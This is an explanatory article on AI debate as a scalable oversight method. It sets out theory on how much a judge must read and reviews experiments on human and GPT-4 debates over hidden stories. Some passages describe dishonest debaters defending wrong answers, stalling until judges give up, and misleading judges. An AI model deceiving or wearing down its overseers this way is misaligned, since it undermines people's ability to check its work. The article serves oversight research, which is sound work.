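# How judge effort grows with task size in AI debate experiments

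## What theory predicts about the judge's workload

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. The systems debate repeatedly and are rewarded based on the judge's verdicts, in the hope that they learn that honest argument wins.

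Most research on debate measures how often the judge gets the answer right. How much work the judge does has received less attention, although it determines whether the method is practical. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated this work for an idealised debate in *Debate is efficient with your time*. The number of bits (single zeros or ones) their judge looks at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In base 2, which all the figures below use, the logarithm rises by one when the problem doubles in size and by about ten when it becomes a thousand times as large.

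### The game and its comparison conditions

In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks the winner, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that is true. Experimenters usually assign the answers rather than letting debaters choose them, so one debater has to defend the wrong answer.

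A judge's score after a debate means little by itself, so experimenters compare it with scores from two simpler arrangements. In direct answering, the judge answers alone. In consultancy, one adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, follow the usual design, in which the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Consultancy is the closest of these arrangements to everyday use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant is wrong so often.

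Human time is the scarce input in all three. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that learns to draft contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions, so an expert should check every passage. But a careful reading of a whole contract yields only one training label, and no developer could pay for that repeatedly. The goal is a procedure that shows a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

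### Narrowing a dispute by halves

A debate can save the judge time because it leaves out most of the possible arguments. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They never compare the beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues picture all possible points and counterpoints as an enormous tree. One debate follows a single path down it, and if both debaters always pick their best reply, the result at the end of that path is the result for the whole tree.

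In their other example, the work the judge saves can be counted. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some limit, and Bob says her count is wrong. The judge can test one number for primality but doesn't have time to test them all.

In a small example, Alice claims that seven of the sixteen numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The correct count is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The rules require her to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says four and three. The lower half does contain four primes, but the upper half contains only two, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 12–15. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges 14–15. Alice must now say which of those two numbers is prime. She picks 15 and loses, because the judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5.

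Alice could have hidden the false prime somewhere else at any stage, but she could not get rid of it. If her total is wrong and her two parts add up to it, at least one part is wrong too, and Bob disputes that part next. Four halvings reduced the dispute from sixteen numbers to one. Starting from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers would take 20 halvings. The judge would check 20 small sums and test one number, while a judge working alone would have to test about a million.

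Whether the judge's effort is logarithmic depends on how task size is measured. Twenty is the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the number of halvings grows linearly with the length of the question, since writing down the limit takes about 20 bits. The amount of effort also depends on the unit, because the judge's work in the same debate can be counted as 20 rounds, as 20 sums and a primality test, or as the few hundred bits in Alice's figures.

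The general theorem of 2018 leaves open how much of the debate the judge must read. It covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input (like *n*² or *n*³, but not 2ⁿ), however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues show that for any such problem, some debate with a polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer under optimal play. But a polynomial-time judge may still read every word of the debate, and the theorem gives no reason to think that reading less would be enough.

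### Debate query complexity

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity, a measure of how many bits a judge must look up to decide a debate correctly. The problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, which both debaters see. (One line of the paper's definitions says the opposite, but that looks like a slip, since the strategies in the proofs depend on the input.) One debater argues for the answer 0 and the other for the answer 1, and they take turns writing bits into a transcript. The judge may then look up bits one at a time, in the input or the transcript, and may use each bit to choose where to look next. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of lookups for which some debate always ends in the right verdict, provided that the honest debater plays well, whatever the dishonest one does.

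The measure puts no limit on the length of the transcript. Nor does it count the judge's thinking time, or the debaters' work.

The main tool for keeping the number small is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to one alleged error. To state it exactly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation as a circuit: a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and puts out one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, puts out 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Any yes-or-no computation on inputs of a fixed length fits this form, and the number of gates measures how much computing there is. All parties know the circuit. Say that Alice argues for the answer 0 and Bob for the answer 1. The debate then runs like this:

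1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, from the first to the last.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate. He is alleging either that Alice's value for this gate does not follow from the gate's two inputs, or that this is the final gate and Alice herself has written 1 there.
3. The judge reads the gate number, then looks up Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Where an input to the gate is part of the original problem, the judge reads it there and does not rely on Alice.
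4. If the three bits break the gate's rule, or if Bob pointed to the final gate and it shows a 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Suppose the right answer is 0. Alice can copy out the true computation, in which every gate follows its rule and the final gate shows 0, so Bob has nothing to point to. Now suppose the right answer is 1. If Alice copies out the true computation, the final gate shows 1 and Bob points there. If she writes 0 at the final gate, she must have broken a rule somewhere, because passing the real input correctly through every gate gives 1. Bob can then win by pointing to one broken rule.

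Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂(*s*) bits. Alice's value for the gate adds one bit and the gate's two inputs add two more, so the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits in total. That is 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates and 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates. The computation and Alice's part of the transcript are both 1,024 times longer for the larger circuit, but the judge reads only ten more bits.

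Those ten bits only tell the judge where to look, and the judge inspects three bits of computation in either case. A person would hardly notice the difference between reading "gate 907" and "gate 907,214", so in practice the curve might look flat. In an earlier form of the result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) proved that cross-examination can settle a computation of *T* steps with a constant number of human judgements, while the time to carry out the check grows with log *T*. (They also use "cross-examination" to mean putting questions to separate copies of a debater that cannot confer.) An experimenter should therefore expect the number of human judgements to stay constant as the task grows, and the number of bits read to rise by a fixed amount each time the task doubles in size. An experiment that confuses the two measures could wrongly report a success or a failure.

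For shallow circuits, the judge can read fewer bits if the debaters use a different method from cross-examination. They walk through the circuit from the final gate back to the input, taking turns to choose which wire to follow, much as Alice and Bob walked down the number range. The judge reads one bit per step and one bit of the input at the end, so the total is the circuit's depth (the number of gates in its longest chain) plus one. For a circuit with *n*² gates and a depth of *n*, the judge reads about *n* bits this way, compared with about 2 log₂(*n*) under cross-examination.

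### The floor under the judge's effort

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no debate can let the judge read only a constant number of bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input. An answer does so if, for each position in the input, there is at least one case in which flipping that single bit flips the answer. For example, whether a string contains an even number of ones depends on every bit. The result does not apply to the question of whether a string begins with a one, because the judge only needs to look up the first bit, even if the string is a billion bits long.

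A judge who makes one lookup can look in only one place. With two lookups there are up to three possible places, because the second lookup may depend on what the first one showed. With three there are up to seven, and in general there are fewer than 2 to the power of the number of lookups. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, each bit must be among these possible places. Otherwise the judge would give the same verdict in two cases that need different ones. The number of lookups must therefore exceed log₂(*n*). Even if the judge can toss coins and is allowed an error rate of one third, the worst case still takes at least log₂(*n*) – 3 lookups.

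The condition matters for experiments because many questions about a long text depend on only a paragraph or two. For these questions, the minimum judge effort in theory does not rise with the length of the text, so it would not be surprising if measured effort stayed flat as texts got longer.

The paper's main theorem matches the lower bound with an upper bound. It shows that the problems debate can settle with a number of lookups proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length that can depend on the input's length but not its content. The judge therefore needs only a logarithmic number of lookups for nearly every problem that efficient debate can decide.

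The proof uses cross-examination a second time, on the judge's own computation. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the polynomial-size computation that the judge would normally run over the whole transcript to find the winner, and Bob points to an error in it. The circuit whose size enters the formula is therefore the one that checks the debate, which can be far smaller than one that solves the problem from scratch. In the other direction, a judge with logarithmically many lookups can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, so the debaters can drop the rounds that the judge could never consult. A lookup table short enough to serve as the crib sheet can then record everything the judge might do.

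### Where "around 20 queries" comes from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in their conclusion that, for an input of one million bits, verification takes "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". The base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.93, so any debate needs at least 20 queries on a question that depends on the whole input. The upper bound that their theorems guarantee depends on the size of the checking circuit.

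| Size of the checking circuit | Gates for a million-bit input | Bits that always suffice |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10⁶ | 23 |
| *n*² | 10¹² | 43 |
| *n*³ | 10¹⁸ | 63 |

For some questions, the judge does need to read only about 20 bits. If the question is "Is there a 1 anywhere in this million-bit string?", the debater who says yes writes down a position, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those and the bit at that position, 21 bits in all. But with a checking circuit of *n*³ gates, the guaranteed upper limit is 63 bits, about three times as many. The notation O(log *n*) doesn't show this difference because it leaves out constant factors.

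The true requirement for a given problem may still be lower than the table's figure, and it would be very hard to show otherwise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that proving a natural problem (formally, one in the class NP) needs log₂(*n*) + 6 lookups, or 26 for a million bits, would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates. The best such lower bound they cite is about 5*n*. The theorems therefore don't fully support the phrase "regardless of the computational complexity", but nobody has a counterexample among ordinary problems.

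For someone planning an experiment, the gap between 20 and 63 matters less than how fast the judge's workload grows, since both numbers are tiny next to a million. If the checking circuit has *n*³ gates, each doubling of the input adds three bits to the upper bound on that workload. A researcher who expected one bit per doubling would wrongly conclude that the theory had failed.

### Assumptions that an experiment can break

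The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power. This matters in the prime-counting game, because Bob must count the primes himself to know which of Alice's two figures is false. A computer can easily do this for a million numbers, but for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it is infeasible, even though the judge's share would still be only a thousand halvings. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call the need for an opponent who can identify the flawed part "a serious obstacle" once debaters have limited computing power. They also observe that when an argument breaks into *q* sub-claims at each of *d* levels, one question to a human can be enough to settle it, but the debaters' own work then grows like *q* to the power *d*. This shifts effort from the judge to the debaters, who face about 9.5 billion claims when there are 99 sub-claims at each of five levels. Other protocols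 exist for debaters with limited computation, but they require the argument to meet extra conditions.

A debater able to find the flaw could still fail to use it, so the theory must separately assume best play. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate verdicts only for debaters that have trained on the judge's decisions until their strategies stop changing. Their experiments, like the earlier ones they follow, used models without this training, so a bad verdict might only mean that the honest debater argued badly.

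In the theory, the judge checks one gate and never gets it wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about this assumption from the start. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. And a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long may come down to a single inference that is short and correct but full of terms the judge has never met. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge's answers can vary at random, and the number of human judgements still stays constant as the computation grows. But that constant can be very large. In their protocol, even a computation that is not very sensitive to small shifts in human opinion (with a sensitivity constant of 1) requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the one disputed step. Presumably they chose that number to make the proof work, and a practical version could use far fewer.

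Most questions put to a human judge also lack the agreed steps and rules that circuits have. The closest equivalent for such questions is an example from the same 2023 paper. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn and writes a plan: find the studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, and run the statistics. Alice carries out the plan and records each decision. Bob objects to one of them, such as the exclusion of a particular study, and human raters consider only whether that study has the flaw. This works to the extent that the plan divides into decisions people can judge one at a time. If the problem lies in how the decisions fit together, Bob may not be able to identify a single faulty step.

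Existing experiments depart most visibly from the last assumption, which is that the transcript can be any length. With the *n*³ circuit and the million-bit input, the judge reads 63 bits, but Alice writes 10¹⁸ bits, roughly 125 petabytes, and Bob has to search through all of them. Real debates are short, and the judge reads them in full. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, for example, the judge answers after viewing the debate. A judge who reads everything spends effort equal to the transcript's length, so the theorem's saving, which comes from reading almost none of the transcript, does not appear.

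The theoretical papers leave testing to others, apart from a small trial in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from a few pixels. The first open problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues list is "Do debates between actual language models exhibit the logarithmic query scaling our theory predicts?" They also ask what happens when the judge is itself a language model, whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and whether the logarithmic scaling still holds when the debaters run out of computing power.

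## Choosing measures of task size and judge effort

To test whether a judge's effort grows with the logarithm of task size, an experimenter first needs a measure of each. The possible measures differ often enough that the same debates can appear to take little effort by one measure and a lot by another.

### Measures of size

Input length is the easiest measure of task size to count, whether in pages, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read). It corresponds to *n* in the theory. The number of computation steps corresponds to the number of gates in the circuit, which appears inside the logarithm in the upper bound. An experimenter can know the exact number of steps for arithmetic or program execution, but can hardly know it for a question about the plot of a novel.

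Depth of argument is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each relies on the one before, and it stands for circuit depth. It can differ greatly from the number of steps. Adding 2,000 numbers takes 1,999 additions in any order. If Alice adds them one after another, the additions form a chain of 1,999, but if she adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, the longest chain is 11. The difference matters when debaters trace the total back one addition at a time, but not under cross-examination.

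Expert completion time can measure the size of any task, including those that nobody could write out as a circuit, but it has no exact counterpart in the theory. It roughly tracks the number of steps if experts work at a steady pace. It also includes time spent reading and looking things up, so it rises, for example, when an expert has to search a longer text for the same sentence.

### The padding trap

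Suppose the answer to a question depends on one sentence in a ten-page report. An experimenter attaches 990 pages of unrelated reports, runs the debate again and finds that the judge reads the same few lines as before. The input is a hundred times as long and the judge's effort has not grown, but this is no evidence for debate. The judge still had only one sentence to assess, so an honest assistant with a search box would have worked as well.

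In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) argue that researchers have to describe tasks by how their complexity grows with input length. In a "needle" task, the model looks for one phrase in unrelated text, so the amount of relevant information stays constant as the text gets longer. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, so the work grows in proportion to the length. In a variant, OOLONG-Pairs, the questions are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 coped well with longer needle tasks, but it scored 44% on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 out of 100 on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000.

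The lower bound requires the answer to depend on every input bit, but this is only a weak safeguard against padding, because each bit has to matter in just one possible case. If the decisive sentence could be anywhere in the 1,000 pages, every page meets this condition. The theory is right that the judge must read a longer address as the text grows, but the rest of the judge's work stays the same. A more demanding test uses tasks where most of the input matters every time, such as an exact count. Researchers can check a task by hiding a random tenth of the text from an expert and asking whether the rest still settles the question. It will about nine times in ten if the answer depends on a single sentence, but almost never if the task is an exact count.

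Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took a partial precaution in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read. The researchers kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, which removed questions that one quotation would settle. But a question that needs five sentences from a story of 28,000 characters might need the same five if the story were ten times as long.

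### Measures of effort

| Measure | What it captures | Closest term in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted characters | Source evidence the judge sees | Lookups in the input |
| All text read | Evidence plus the debaters' arguments | Lookups in the input and the transcript |
| Rounds | Exchanges before the verdict | Number of rounds, which the theory doesn't limit |
| Queries | Separate things the judge looks up or decides | Lookups of single bits, or whole human judgements |
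| Minutes | A person's reading and thinking | None |
| Model tokens | A model judge's reading and written reasoning | Lookups for the reading, none for the reasoning |

Different measures of judge effort can rank the same debates in opposite orders. Michael and colleagues ran some debates between people and others between copies of GPT-4, all with human judges. The human debates averaged 2.7 rounds with 362 characters of new quotation per round, and the GPT-4 debates averaged 3.8 rounds with 127. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 980 quoted characters per human debate and 480 per AI debate. Measured by rounds, the judges did about 40% more work on the AI debates, but measured by quoted evidence they did about half as much. Measured by total text, they did about 25% more, since the AI debates ran to roughly 4,500 characters and the human debates to 3,600.

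Model tokens are easy to undercount. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the main model never receives the whole text. It receives the text's length and a short opening, then writes code that sends slices to other copies of itself or to a smaller model. On OOLONG-Pairs, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 58 and the average cost per question from 16 to 33 cents. If a judge worked this way and the experimenter counted only the tokens the main model read, the judge's effort would look nearly constant as the text grew, even though the other models had read all of it.

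### The number of queries and the cost of each

In debate theory, a "query" can mean either a lookup of one bit, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), or a whole question put to human judgement, as in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and the work of Li and colleagues. Every one-bit lookup takes the same effort, but the effort of answering a whole question may vary.

A judge can read "the mistake is on page 40" in a moment, but deciding whether the clause on that page is valid may require a definition from page 2, an amendment from page 310 and some knowledge of the law. If longer contracts have more cross-references, the judge's one query takes longer as the contract grows, and counting queries doesn't measure that increase. This problem doesn't arise with circuits, because every gate has two inputs however large the circuit is. It is also mostly absent from the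 prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, although the numbers in that game get longer as the task grows.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides an estimate of the human time needed to answer one query. In the study, 475 people used online research to judge whether individual AI-written sentences were accurate. They rated about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, and were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of five or six raters per sentence raised accuracy to 80.6% but increased the human time per answer to about 13 minutes.

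The number of human queries can also grow, depending on how fragile the argument is. In an example from Li and colleagues, a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice asserts that 66 do and the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is wrong about at least 17. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by checking one of her 66 at random. If she asserts that exactly 50 do, being wrong about a single paper makes the claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to small errors.

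Even an argument that passes this test needs many more human judgements as it gets deeper. If Bob's chance is one in four at each level, his chance of reaching a false claim five levels down may be as low as 1 in 1,024. Being confident of catching Alice then takes on the order of a thousand runs or more, each ending in a human judgement. Experiments with such arguments should therefore record the arguments' depth and sensitivity as well as the length of the input.

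### When people's speed, confidence and accuracy diverge

Minutes seem the most natural measure of human effort, and they include the time spent on each query. But the time people take to check something depends heavily on how it is displayed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for errors in step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. With plain text, participants detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram of the same steps, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. All the solutions had four to seven steps, so the study doesn't measure how effort grows with task size. But because a change of layout can make checking faster and more accurate, an experimenter who compares small and large tasks has to keep the layout the same.

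In other cases people get faster without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for reviewing a web-browsing AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. If the pattern holds, a researcher who measured only time would report a gain in efficiency, and one who relied on the judges' confidence would believe that accuracy had improved.

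Jain and colleagues found that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. Search results and evidence from an AI assistant helped their raters, whereas its verdicts and confidence scores led them to rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping. If judges always get the small tasks first, the effect of practice will be mixed up with the effect of size, so the order should be random.

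### Model judges and long inputs

Model judges are cheaper than people and aren't subject to boredom, but many become less accurate as their input grows. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. On questions about long documents, its accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Two ordinary language models also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. On a separate test, all three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and three Llama models lost more than 25 percentage points between those lengths.

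How much accuracy judges lose as length grows varies with the model and the material. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), where judges compare pairs of items, GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 78% to 44%, although the 44% figure rests on nine items. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), four strong models judged texts from six collections. Accuracy generally declined with length in three collections but showed no steady decline in the others.

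Padding can therefore also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a task look harder when it has only impaired the judge's reading. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into exam questions. With 30,000 tokens of padding, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

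Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length itself is usually not why models do worse on long inputs, at least when they only have to find a fact. One small model stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the evidence, some of which contradicted it. Liu tested one artificial task on models far smaller than today's leading ones. But a debate transcript is full of rival claims about the same facts, so it may be particularly hard for a weak model to judge.

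Liu recommends a control with visible neutral text, which would suit debate experiments well. The experimenter pads a small task to the length of a large one and gives the padded task and the large task to the same judge. If the judge does equally badly on both, the problem is the length of the input, and the experimenter has learned little about how well debate works on harder tasks.

### Who decides when the judge has seen enough

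In many experiments, researchers fix the length of the debate in advance. If every debate has three rounds with the character limits that Michael and colleagues used, the judge reads at most 4,500 characters from the debaters, including 1,500 of quotation, whether the source has 28,000 characters or 2.8 million. Effort looks constant because the rules cap it, and only accuracy can vary with task size. Reporting quotation as a share of the source is even more misleading. The share falls from about 5% to 0.05%, which looks like a large gain in efficiency but is due entirely to the longer source.

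Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the correct one, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Moving from 80% to 83% on the correct answer roughly offsets the penalty for one round. This design lets effort vary with the task, but effort then depends on how much debate the judge believes is enough. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. A dishonest debater could also stall until the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes. If judges give up after about the same time on every large task, effort will level off while accuracy falls.

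A third option is to vary the budget by giving judges different limits on tasks of the same size. This requires several groups of judges for every size, but it directly measures how much accuracy each additional unit of effort adds.

### Effort at a set accuracy

The quantity to compare with the theory is the smallest budget at which judges reach a chosen accuracy on tasks of a given size. This accuracy must be higher than judges achieve without help and lower than the maximum the questions allow. Michael and colleagues, for example, put that maximum at about 92.5% for their questions because some were ambiguous.

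In this invented example, judges decide whether a ledger's stated total is correct. They cannot add up the whole ledger, but the debaters can direct them to particular subtotals and entries. The experimenter limits how many of these they may check. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Entries in the ledger | 4 checks | 8 checks | 12 checks | 16 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
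| 256 | 74 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 77 | 85 | 88 |

To reach 85% accuracy, the judges need 4, 8 and 12 checks. They need four more each time the ledger becomes 16 times as long, which is consistent with logarithmic growth, although three points are too few to establish it. If a researcher had given every judge eight checks, effort would have stayed constant and accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 77% as the ledger grew.

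Suppose that a check takes one minute in the smallest ledger, two in the next and four in the largest, because entries in larger ledgers refer to more invoices. The judges' time is then 4, 16 and 48 minutes. It rises by 12 minutes and then by 32, whereas logarithmic growth would add the same amount each time. The number of checks needed also depends on the target accuracy. To reach 90%, the judges need 8 checks for the smallest ledger and 16 for the next, and 16 are too few for the largest.

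## Debates over a text the judge cannot read, with checked quotations

The debate experiments that measured judge effort most fully used hidden-text tasks, in which the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. The debaters show the judge short excerpts, and software confirms that each one is verbatim. The judge sees no other part of the story, so experimenters can count how much of it the judge saw before the verdict.

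Hiding the text from the judge also gives researchers an expert and a non-expert without finding a real specialist. The judge may be as clever as the debaters but hasn't read the story.

### Where the stories come from

Nearly all of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. The question writers read each text in full. Other workers then had 45 seconds per question to find the answer by skimming or searching. Half of the questions were too hard for most of these workers to answer in that time, and debate researchers use this half.

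Each question has four answers, of which debate researchers usually keep the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting. A judge who guesses is therefore right half the time. Because the stories are obscure fiction, judges can rarely do better from general knowledge. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

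### Debates and consultancies between people

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies in 2023. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge ended the session. The judge could ask questions every round. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant's limits were twice as high, so that one round of consultancy could contain as much material as one round of debate.

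Judges were right in 84% of the debates with human debaters and 74% of the consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges). The researchers also introduced consultancy months after they started collecting debates, so the participants had more practice at debate.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges' accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

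### How much effort debate saved

Michael and colleagues write that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, measured in rounds. We can estimate two other measures of effort from their averages for rounds and for characters per round.

| Condition | Accuracy | Rounds | Quoted characters | All characters from debaters or consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 977 | 3,561 |
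| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 1,608 | 4,016 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 483 | 4,514 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 710 | 3,889 |

The last two columns are products of averages, so they are approximate and would be off if, for instance, long sessions contained less quotation per round than short ones. The quotation figures for sessions between people match the paper's percentages, which are 3.5% of the story in debate and 5.8% in consultancy, for stories that average 27,700 characters.

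Human debate took 61% as much quotation as human consultancy, 68% as many rounds and about 89% as much text for the judge to read. Text fell less than rounds because debaters filled 88% of the space they had in each round, while consultants filled 67%. The number of rounds also affects the judge's effort because the judge writes a message of up to 750 characters in each one. The table does not include these messages.

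With human debaters, debate was more efficient than consultancy on all three measures, saving between 11% and 39% depending on the measure. GPT-4's debates used 32% less quotation and 10% fewer rounds than its consultancies, but 16% more text.

These figures don't compare effort at equal accuracy. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time when they stopped. Reaching debate's 84% would presumably have taken them more rounds, if it was possible at all, so debate's advantage at equal accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

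The judges' scores also help show whether the effort was worthwhile. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops there scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people, the only condition in which judges learned enough to make up for the penalty of 0.05 per extra round. In the other three conditions the averages were between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges would have scored better by saying 50–50 at the start and stopping. The scoring is harsh on confident mistakes, and putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3.

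Consultancies needed more quotation because the judge had little reason to believe a consultant's unquoted claims. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, but a consultant has no opponent, so judges learned to demand evidence. In feedback sessions, participants recommended asking the consultant for lines from parts of the story that had not come up yet, even lines picked at random. Such spot checks would become less useful as the text gets longer, because ten excerpts of 250 characters cover 9% of an average story in this study but only 0.9% of one ten times as long. Judge effort may therefore grow much more with text length in consultancy than in debate, but these experiments didn't test that.

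### Judges who stopped too early

Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts and found that many judges had not given the debaters a chance to answer. A quarter of the wrong debate verdicts came after a single round, and another 8% came immediately after the judge had switched sides. Together these make up a third of the mistakes, or about eight debates. In consultancies, the corresponding figures were 8% and 4%.

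The researchers had set the penalty low on purpose. They suspect that judges stopped anyway because the time and effort of another round deterred them, even though they were paid by the hour.

The average of 2.7 rounds may therefore be too low, but the distortion is small at this task size. If all eight debates had lasted one more round, the average would have risen to about 2.75, and accuracy by at most five percentage points. As a remedy, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening statements and after any change of mind.

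### One story length gives one point

Measuring how effort grows requires tasks of clearly different sizes, but the texts in QuALITY vary little in length. They have between about 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, with an average of 5,159. The lengths cluster around two peaks, one for *Slate* magazine articles and one for Gutenberg stories, and Michael and colleagues used only the Gutenberg stories. Pang and colleagues also set a maximum of 6,000 words and shortened about 40% of the Gutenberg texts to fit, so many of the stories are about equally long.

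As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the 154 human debates had been about stories of 4,000 tokens and half about stories of 8,000. If the number of rounds grew in proportion to length, the averages would be about 1.8 and 3.6. The standard deviation was 1.1 rounds, so that difference would be obvious. But if rounds grew with the logarithm of length, the averages would be about 2.6 and 2.8. The standard error of the difference would be nearly 0.2, so an experimenter could not distinguish this growth from no growth. It would take around 800 debates to have a good chance of detecting it.

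Michael and colleagues released their transcripts, but apparently no one has published an analysis of how judge effort varied with story length. Such an analysis might rule out proportional growth if the stories differ enough in length, but it could not show that growth is logarithmic.

Restoring the missing parts of the shortened stories would make the texts longer but not the problems larger, because the question writers never saw those parts. Even within the existing texts, the relevant evidence is usually in a few places. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, includes 20 of the longer stories and reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs. Pang and colleagues asked their readers how much of the text each question required. Readers answered a third or more for only 26% of the hard questions.

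These ratings would be a better measure of task size than story length, because they describe how much evidence the answer depends on. A researcher could check whether judges asked for more quoted text on the questions that readers thought needed more context. However, agreement among the readers was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so any relationship would be harder to detect.

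### When the judge can look at the text

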